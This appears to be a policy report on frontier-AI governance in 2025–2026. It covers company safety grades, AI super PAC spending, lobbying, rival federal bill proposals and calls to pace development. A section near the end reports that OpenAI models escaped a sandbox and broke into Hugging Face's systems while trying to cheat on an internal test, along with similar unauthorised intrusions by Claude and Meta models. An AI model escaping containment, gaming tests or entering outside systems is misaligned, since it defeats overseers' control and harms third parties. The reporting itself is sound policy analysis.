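In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X had Grok alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, traced the problem back to the summer of 2025 in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and found that Grok produced harmful content even in "Kids Mode". xAI limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By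 then regulators in several countries had opened investigations.

The episode did not clearly breach xAI's framework, which is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's policy is also limited to catastrophes, and OpenAI's to severe harm on a similar scale. Companies usually cover sexual images in their ordinary usage rules, and xAI's already banned sexual images of children. But this misuse was easy to foresee and much easier to block than the dangers in the frameworks, so the episode is a reason to doubt that xAI would catch a subtler problem before release.

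### How outsiders graded them

The best-known comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. Independent experts use public documents and material the companies supply to grade them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and is openly intended to pressure them to improve.

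In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, and OpenAI came second with a C and 2.28, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI received an F with 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. It had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the December 2025 edition. In that earlier edition, xAI already had one of the worst possible grades for existential safety, according to Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*.

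Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too small to mean much. A full letter grade is worth one point, so the gap is little more than a third of a grade, and the experts could have closed it by weighing one area differently. OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI scored so much lower that no reasonable change in the weights would bring it level with the other two.

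The institute also organised the 2023 pause letter, so it has strong views about what companies should do. Those views probably make its grades harsher overall, but they don't explain the order of the three companies. Musk signed the letter and gave the institute $10 million in 2015, yet his company, xAI, came last.

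## Election money, lobbying and lawsuits, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI's president and a group of investors launched a fund to elect politicians who favoured light regulation of AI. A rival fund, which Anthropic later helped pay for, followed within months. Both work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. The main restriction is that super PACs may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate contributions with them (EconoTimes, *Musk's $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus*, 2026).

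Super PACs must name their donors, but they can take money from 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which do not have to name theirs. The public then learns the nonprofit's name but not who funded it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* raises this problem about Anthropic's side in particular.

### Leading the Future and OpenAI

The industry fund, Leading the Future, started with a promise of $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). The fund supports a single national set of AI rules, and in 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption with its nonprofit arm, Build American AI. It copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had raised enough money to reward friends and punish opponents in both parties.

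It therefore has two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another AI-funded advertisement called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The network raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, together 31% of the total. All the Brockmans' money arrived in September 2025 and made up half of the $50.3 million that NOTUS reported for that year. Leading the Future (2026) declared exactly $25 million for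 the following quarter, which is consistent with second gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz.

OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026. The company responded publicly on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

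The filings support the claim about super PACs, since they name the Brockmans and not OpenAI. The claim about distance is weaker. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that the statement left out Lehane's part in founding the group. OpenAI acknowledges that he was consulted at the start but says he is not involved now. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked.

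Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, make all the decisions. Leamer may have said "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. Build American AI does not publish its donors, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is one of them.

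OpenAI also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. This can be true only of direct gifts, because Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, when half of Leading the Future's money came from the Brockmans.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that works with both parties. It wanted the group to support policies including transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) argued that these policies were not for its own benefit because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. That argument is fair for transparency rules, but export controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

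A second $20 million followed in July. Anthropic (2026) said then that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". It had not mentioned this restriction when it announced the first gift.

Public First Action also funds super PACs, mainly Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. By the end of September it had given these two PACs $23.3 million, about 80% of the money they had raised. It could have given that much without using Anthropic's money. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Anthropic had supplied only $20 million of the $80 million the group said it had raised by the end of June.

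Even so, the restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and polling, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action need not name those donors, so outsiders cannot check who they are. Leading the Future is more open about its donors, since named individuals gave more than 90% of its money.

The restriction also doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. On 4 May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a third super PAC, Public First. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter and transferred $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Most of Amodei's gift therefore almost certainly went towards electing Democrats.

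| | Leading the Future's network | Public First's two party super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $80.8 million | $29.2 million by 30 September |
| Largest source | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million | Public First Action, $23.3 million |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million by 1 December |
| Of this, spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

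The right-hand column combines the figures in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a former employee of the data company Palantir, helped write the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safely Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan, where the primary would probably decide the election.

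Leading the Future attacked him early, warning in one advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By 19 February it had spent $1.1 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that AI-related groups had spent about $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him by the vote on 23 June. A super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen contributed $3.3 million of the $19 million, so not all of it came from Anthropic's allies. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts Jobs and Democracy PAC's share at $13.2 million, while Transformer puts it at $15 million.

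Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39.1%, according to AInauten. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, so Leading the Future should not get credit for the result. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million, but the seat still went to a supporter of the law it disliked. The spending makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, which is how Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, explained it to Rogelberg. Virtually all the money the network spent opposing candidates in 2026 went against Bores, and the rest of its spending supported other candidates.

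The attacks on Bores probably failed as a warning. He lost by only about four points, and he told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the attacks had helped to raise AI as an issue. Leading the Future even endorsed the RAISE Act during 2026. But the race also gives little support to the idea that money can elect advocates of regulation, because Bores lost with more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

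Both networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

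Its largest general election expense was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Public First called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly across the country and lost both houses of Congress, so the defeats are weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules.

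### Musk's donations

Musk gave far more than everyone else in this account combined. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) puts his donations to Republican causes at $445.6 million by 14 October, more than five times what Leading the Future raised. The figure includes money from a nonprofit he controls. America PAC, the super PAC he founded to turn out Republican voters, received $216 million.

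Another $168 million went to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates. The fund passed $158 million to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the party's candidate in Texas, in two transfers, each a day after Musk gave the fund the same amount. The filings don't show that Musk arranged this, though the timing makes it likely. Paxton lost to the Democrat, James Talarico.

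Colvin (2026), in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*, described the purpose of Musk's gifts as saving the Republican majorities in Congress. The reporting on these gifts doesn't tie them to AI policy or attribute any of them to xAI. A Republican Congress would have been more likely to override state AI laws, which would have suited xAI, but Musk's other businesses also have interests in Washington. Two weeks after the defeat, Musk played down his support for the party and said "I'm not MAGA", according to Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending*.

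Donation records can establish little about a company. The filings give a donor's name and employer and the amount and date of the gift, but not the reason for it. Trackers often group gifts by employer. Citation Needed, for example, lists $3.15 million from Amodei and five of his employees under "Anthropic PBC", although none of it was the company's money. Grouping gifts this way would also make OpenAI appear to have funded both sides, because some of its employees gave to Public First.

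A donation from an executive is more informative than one from an engineer. Brockman and Amodei help decide what their companies ask of governments, and they probably wouldn't spend millions opposing policies they support at work. Their donations are therefore reasonable evidence of what the leadership wants, but not proof of company policy.

### Lobbying, subpoenas and lawsuits

Lobbying reports are better evidence, because companies file them about their own spending. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Issue One in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Anthropic's spending had more than quadrupled in a year and OpenAI's had nearly doubled, so in the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent less than $390,000 and OpenAI a little over $510,000.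 Anthropic therefore went from spending less than OpenAI to spending about 50% more.

These are small sums by the industry's standards. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI's share was probably only a few million. The comparison does not include xAI. The totals cover every subject a company raises with the government, so some of Anthropic's increase may have had nothing to do with safety rules. For instance, Anthropic hired a firm with close ties to Trump after a dispute with the Pentagon.

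In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy also delivered an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a nonprofit campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI was looking for evidence that Musk, who was suing it, directed or funded its critics. Calvin disclosed the subpoena that October and accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents. Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on X that Encode had filed in support of Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, and that a subpoena was a normal response.

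Kwon's answer justifies asking Encode about Musk, but not demanding the group's communications about SB 53, which Calvin said the subpoena also covered. That bill had no obvious connection to Musk's complaint about OpenAI's change of structure.

The Platformer column *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists the subpoena as one of several examples of OpenAI resisting regulation. Another is OpenAI's support in 2026 for an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability when someone used their models to cause serious harm. To qualify, a developer had to have published safety reports and not have caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally".

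The bill would have excused ordinary carelessness. If a developer skipped a test that most of its competitors run, and its model then helped someone attack a power grid, a court might well find the developer negligent but not reckless, and the victims would get nothing from it. Laws such as SB 53 let companies choose most of their own precautions, so the threat of lawsuits is one of the few outside pressures to choose good ones.

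OpenAI stopped supporting the bill after its own employees objected, and endorsed a much stronger Illinois measure, SB 315, which the legislature passed. Build American AI then also endorsed SB 315. Transformer saw this as a sign that the network was moving with OpenAI, although both may have been responding to the same change in public opinion. The reversal is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than Brockman's donations are, because the company took both positions in its own name.

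xAI has challenged state laws directly. Its December 2025 suit against California's law on training data argued that the required disclosures would expose trade secrets and compel the company to speak. In 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by algorithms. According to Platformer, xAI said this law would make it spread the state's ideology, especially on racial justice.

Neither law deals with the catastrophic risks that Musk has warned about, so the suits do not directly contradict his support for SB 1047. But if courts accept that a state cannot make a developer publish facts about its training data, another developer could try the same argument against the requirement to publish a safety framework.

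## January to July 2026: rival proposals for a federal law

Four plans for governing frontier models appeared between 2 and 10 June 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has the same date. Two members of Congress released a draft bill on 4 June, and Anthropic published a proposal on 10 June. The plans differed most over whether the government should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market.

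### Amodei's move from transparency to tests

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay warning that very powerful AI could help terrorists make biological weapons and help governments repress their citizens. His requests to lawmakers were still modest. He wanted them to start with transparency laws like SB 53 and add stricter rules as evidence of particular dangers became clearer, though he thought the time for targeted rules on biological weapons might be near.

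By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. He wrote that such models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure, and that serious biological risks might soon follow. He now wanted to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high standards.

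Amodei explained his earlier caution much as Anthropic had in 2024, arguing that an early law might have missed the real risks. He added that, in Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, requirements of little value could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. This is a good argument for rules that an agency can revise.

Amodei's history leaves out that he asked the Senate for compulsory tests in 2023. The June proposal partly returns to that position. It also reverses Anthropic's objection to injunctions in SB 1047, although Amodei had said at the time that detailed rules might make sense in two or three years.

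### Anthropic's framework

The rules in Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the European one. The spending test would cover a developer that uses huge amounts of computing power before it has much to sell.

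Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a system card with each significantly more capable model, and a report on overall risk at least every six months. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents would include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater danger.

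Each developer would also need an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. It would have to protect trade secrets, but the company could not otherwise stop it from publishing criticism.

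A company that chooses its own evaluator has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledged this and suggested that officials could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, or that the industry could pay evaluators from a common fund. But it offered these only as possibilities, so a law could follow the framework's main recommendations and still let companies choose their own evaluators.

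Anthropic was also less definite about blocking power than Amodei's essay suggests. It offered lawmakers a range of options and said they could begin with a lighter version. In the fullest version, an agency could act on four grounds:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
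- the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, however, if intelligence officials knew of a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed, the agency could do nothing about it as long as the company had completed the required paperwork.

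The comparison with the FAA makes Anthropic's proposal sound stricter than it is. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but Anthropic's text requires regular outside evaluation without tying it to each release. If a company published a risk report in January and released a stronger model in February, with a system card it wrote itself, outsiders might not review that model's risks until after the July report. The remedies Anthropic listed also do not include stopping a training run, although a model could escape control or speed up research inside the company before its release.

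Much of the framework, like the transparency standard Amodei proposed in 2025, would turn Anthropic's existing practice into law, which gives the company a commercial interest in it. The blocking power is an exception, because Anthropic has some of the strongest models and would be among the most likely targets.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress adopt nationwide the requirements shared by the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" because Congress would copy rules first written by the states. Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, protect model weights and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

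OpenAI also wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute. Once CAISI had enough skill and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. Federal agencies would not be allowed to use frontier systems that had skipped a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate. This was much stricter than the voluntary testing OpenAI had offered in March 2025. It was also stricter than Anthropic's framework in one way, because it required testing before release.

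CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not stop the release. The company would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of people or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. For example, if five developers each submitted six models a year and CAISI could finish only 20 evaluations on time, 10 of the 30 models could be released without a completed test. That number would rise if the companies released models faster.

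Khan (2026) considered this deadline the weakest part of the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. She suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the model be released automatically. She accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to avoid a single government censor, but pointed out that neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Her objection is strongest for the dangers OpenAI itself chose to focus on, such as loss of control and biological weapons.

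OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Khan's main finding was that OpenAI's blueprint specified this preemption far more fully than the measurements, definitions and assessors on which the rest of the plan relied. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI left it to CAISI to develop one with help from the companies. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", though the duties on testing and whistleblowers depend on that term. Khan compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

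If Congress overrode state law at once and CAISI took years to build its tests, the country could lose working rules before their replacements were ready. The danger is smaller for publication and whistleblower rules, which Khan thought could start quickly because lawmakers have models to copy. The larger loss would be the states' freedom to pass stronger rules while they waited for the federal tests. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until CAISI was ready, which OpenAI's wording permits but does not require.

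Khan also doubted that the country needed a new industry of private assessors to check about five leading developers, since government staff could do it. She worried more that companies would help write the measurements used to decide whether their own models count as dangerous. OpenAI is right that most of the expertise is inside the companies, which is a reason to ask for their help and to have CAISI publish the methods and make the final decision.

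Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and even then only on the functions Congress had taken over. Under its proposal, obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI also rejected "blanket safe harbors" from liability, after briefly supporting one in Illinois. Both companies still wanted a national standard, but Anthropic would accept preemption only with a strict law, while OpenAI would accept it with a law that could not block a model's release.

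### The executive order and the controls on Claude

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for developers to submit frontier models to the government before release. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) describes the order as a compromise between security hawks, who wanted compulsory reviews, and officials who wanted AI to advance quickly. The order also directed federal agencies to strengthen government systems and critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

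OpenAI welcomed the order in its blueprint as "an important step forward", and Amodei was grateful for it as an incremental move toward a larger role for government. Both OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory testing, so they evidently thought the order was too weak to serve as a permanent system.

The voluntary approach lasted ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public altogether. The institute said this amounted to licensing and argued that Congress needed to write a proper law. Two Democrats and two Republicans, including Obernolte, asked the department what legal authority, technical tests and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo,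 *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The administration lifted the controls around the start of July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Amodei had asked for a government power to block models two days before the government blocked two of Anthropic's. The episode supports his argument that such a power needs listed grounds, equal treatment of companies and quick court review. It also weakens OpenAI's case for an evaluator that can only advise, because officials who wanted to stop a release used a law written for another purpose. An administration willing to do that might use a purpose-built power even more freely, but companies could more easily challenge decisions made under published criteria.

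Uncertainty about the order continued into the summer. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government was already testing models' cyber abilities but had not finished the standards and timelines for doing so, which he expected by early August. On 4 August the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published a letter in which five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque.

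### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft covering frontier models, fraud, jobs, education and research. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In June the House Science Committee approved another Obernolte bill, which would put CAISI into law.

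The June draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, each would also have had to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by CAISI, to audit its compliance and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. CAISI would have received $100 million a year. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls this an order of magnitude more than the existing $15 million, though it is a little under seven times as much.

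For three years, the draft would have overridden every state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The July bill changed who was covered. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over three years, including those of affiliates:

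- Every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, also publishes a safety framework and undergoes an annual audit.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also keeps a verification organisation to assess its safeguards.

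A developer has to meet both conditions to move up a tier, so one that had spent $20 billion but earned almost nothing would escape the audits. Anthropic's framework would cover it. According to Trahan's summary, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. This is a problem for the compute threshold, which may need to be lowered as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to build equally capable models.

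The verification organisations would also apply a strange standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $500 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, less than the benefits, so on a simple reading the model passes. The company would also collect some of the benefits while the public bore most of the harm.

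The bill's most important addition was a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A verification organisation that found an imminent risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

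Unlike the remedies Anthropic listed, this power covers training, but it applies only in an emergency. The Secretary could not use it just because a developer had skipped its tests. The power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another intervention like the one of 12 June harder, unless officials gave a different reason.

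The bill would preempt state law on fewer subjects than earlier proposals. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This resembles Anthropic's condition that Congress override only the functions it takes over, though nothing in the bill's summary shows that the sponsors took the idea from Anthropic. The summary gives no expiry date for the preemption. It refers to "new" obligations but lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so it is unclear how much of SB 53 would survive.

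The draft's whistleblower section is missing from the bill's summary, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for whistleblower protection. Neither text includes OpenAI's proposal for compulsory government testing before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) takes roughly the position stated in its title.

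### Where the companies stood on the bill

OpenAI gave the draft the warmest response. Eight days before the bill appeared, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" with many provisions worth supporting, and asked Congress to think carefully about CAISI's role in testing. In the meantime, he urged the states to keep to what the three existing laws have in common. He also repeated OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that federal experts should handle national security risks.

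Anthropic apparently took no public position on the bill by name. Under Anthropic's own framework, the bill did not yet justify overriding state law, because its compute threshold was ten times higher than the framework's and it required outside assessment of safeguards only for the largest developers.

Khan's analysis, the sponsors' documents and Lehane's survey of the debate contain no proposal for a federal law from xAI or Musk, and no position from either on the draft, the bill or the executive order. Musk may have stated one elsewhere, because he often gives his views in posts and private conversations. xAI had a stake in the legislation. The June draft would have overridden California's law on training data, which xAI was challenging in court, while the narrower July bill probably would not. The bill would count SpaceX's revenue when assigning xAI to a tier, so xAI could not avoid the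 strictest tier on the basis of Grok's sales alone.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Mark (2026) reported in *No AI regulation until next year* that in mid-September Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill, evidently this one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by then.

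| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | "Most capable" models, no figure | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties at higher revenue and spending |
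| **Tester** | Independent evaluator, possibly a government agency later | CAISI before release, plus private auditors and assessors | Private organisations licensed by CAISI | Annual auditor for large developers, plus a licensed private organisation for very large ones |
| **Blocking power** | Several options, on listed grounds | None for CAISI | No emergency power, but attorneys general could seek injunctions | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
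| **Preemption** | Only after an equally strict federal law, and only on the same functions | State laws on the same frontier risks | State laws on AI model development, for three years | New state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| **Penalty** | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, no figure | "Enforceable consequences", no figure | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order, with criminal liability if wilful |

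## June to September 2026: the companies endorse a slower pace

None of the four plans of early June 2026 would have limited how fast AI as a whole advanced. Separately, Anthropic said in June that an option to slow or pause AI development would be good for the world, and OpenAI called for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown.

Neither company offered to slow down alone. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone, which is consistent with wanting a collective option. OpenAI's international body resembles the inspection agency that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed in 2023. But an option to slow down is of little use unless someone has the authority to use it and can check that everyone complies, and in June nobody had that authority or a way to check compliance. An accident at OpenAI soon made the subject more urgent.

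### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the week of 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment without direct internet access. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The models were trying to cheat on an internal test, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Other accounts describe a swarm of agents working together; developers can run many copies of one model at once.

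The break-in did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but it alarmed people because no human had told the models to attack anyone. Companies other than OpenAI had similar incidents. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation during evaluations, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

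Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and the following week he told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest. The break-in made pacing a present concern, whereas in 2023 he had suggested a yearly limit on the growth of models' abilities only for some future superintelligence.

### Musk's plan for rivals to review each other

Musk made his own proposal in an interview with *The Economist*, recorded on 20 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and published three days later. He wanted the leading companies to discuss safety and security on a call every few weeks. They would also give each other a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem a rival had found. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether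 a model was fit for release. He wanted the system to start immediately and thought even six months was a long time to wait.

Rivals have the expertise that government testers often lack, and they have every reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, because delaying a competitor's launch is worth money. But if each company knows that its own model will be reviewed next, they may all go easy on each other.

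The workload would be heavy. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models within the previous month. If each released one model a month and gave the other three companies two weeks to review it, every company would have six weeks of reviewing to do each month and would need at least two full-time review teams. The companies would also have to show unreleased models to the people most likely to copy them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, but even they do not show each other unreleased models. xAI was not a member, so Musk could have started on his first suggestion by having xAI join.

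Musk's plan would not have prevented the accident that OpenAI disclosed that same week, because the models escaped during an internal test and the plan's review would take place only shortly before release. The plan also requires much less of companies than SB 1047, the bill with compulsory outside audits that Musk had endorsed in 2024.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to "support an international effort" to produce the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". The signatories argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that society might need more time, but that competition kept each company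 and country from slowing down alone.

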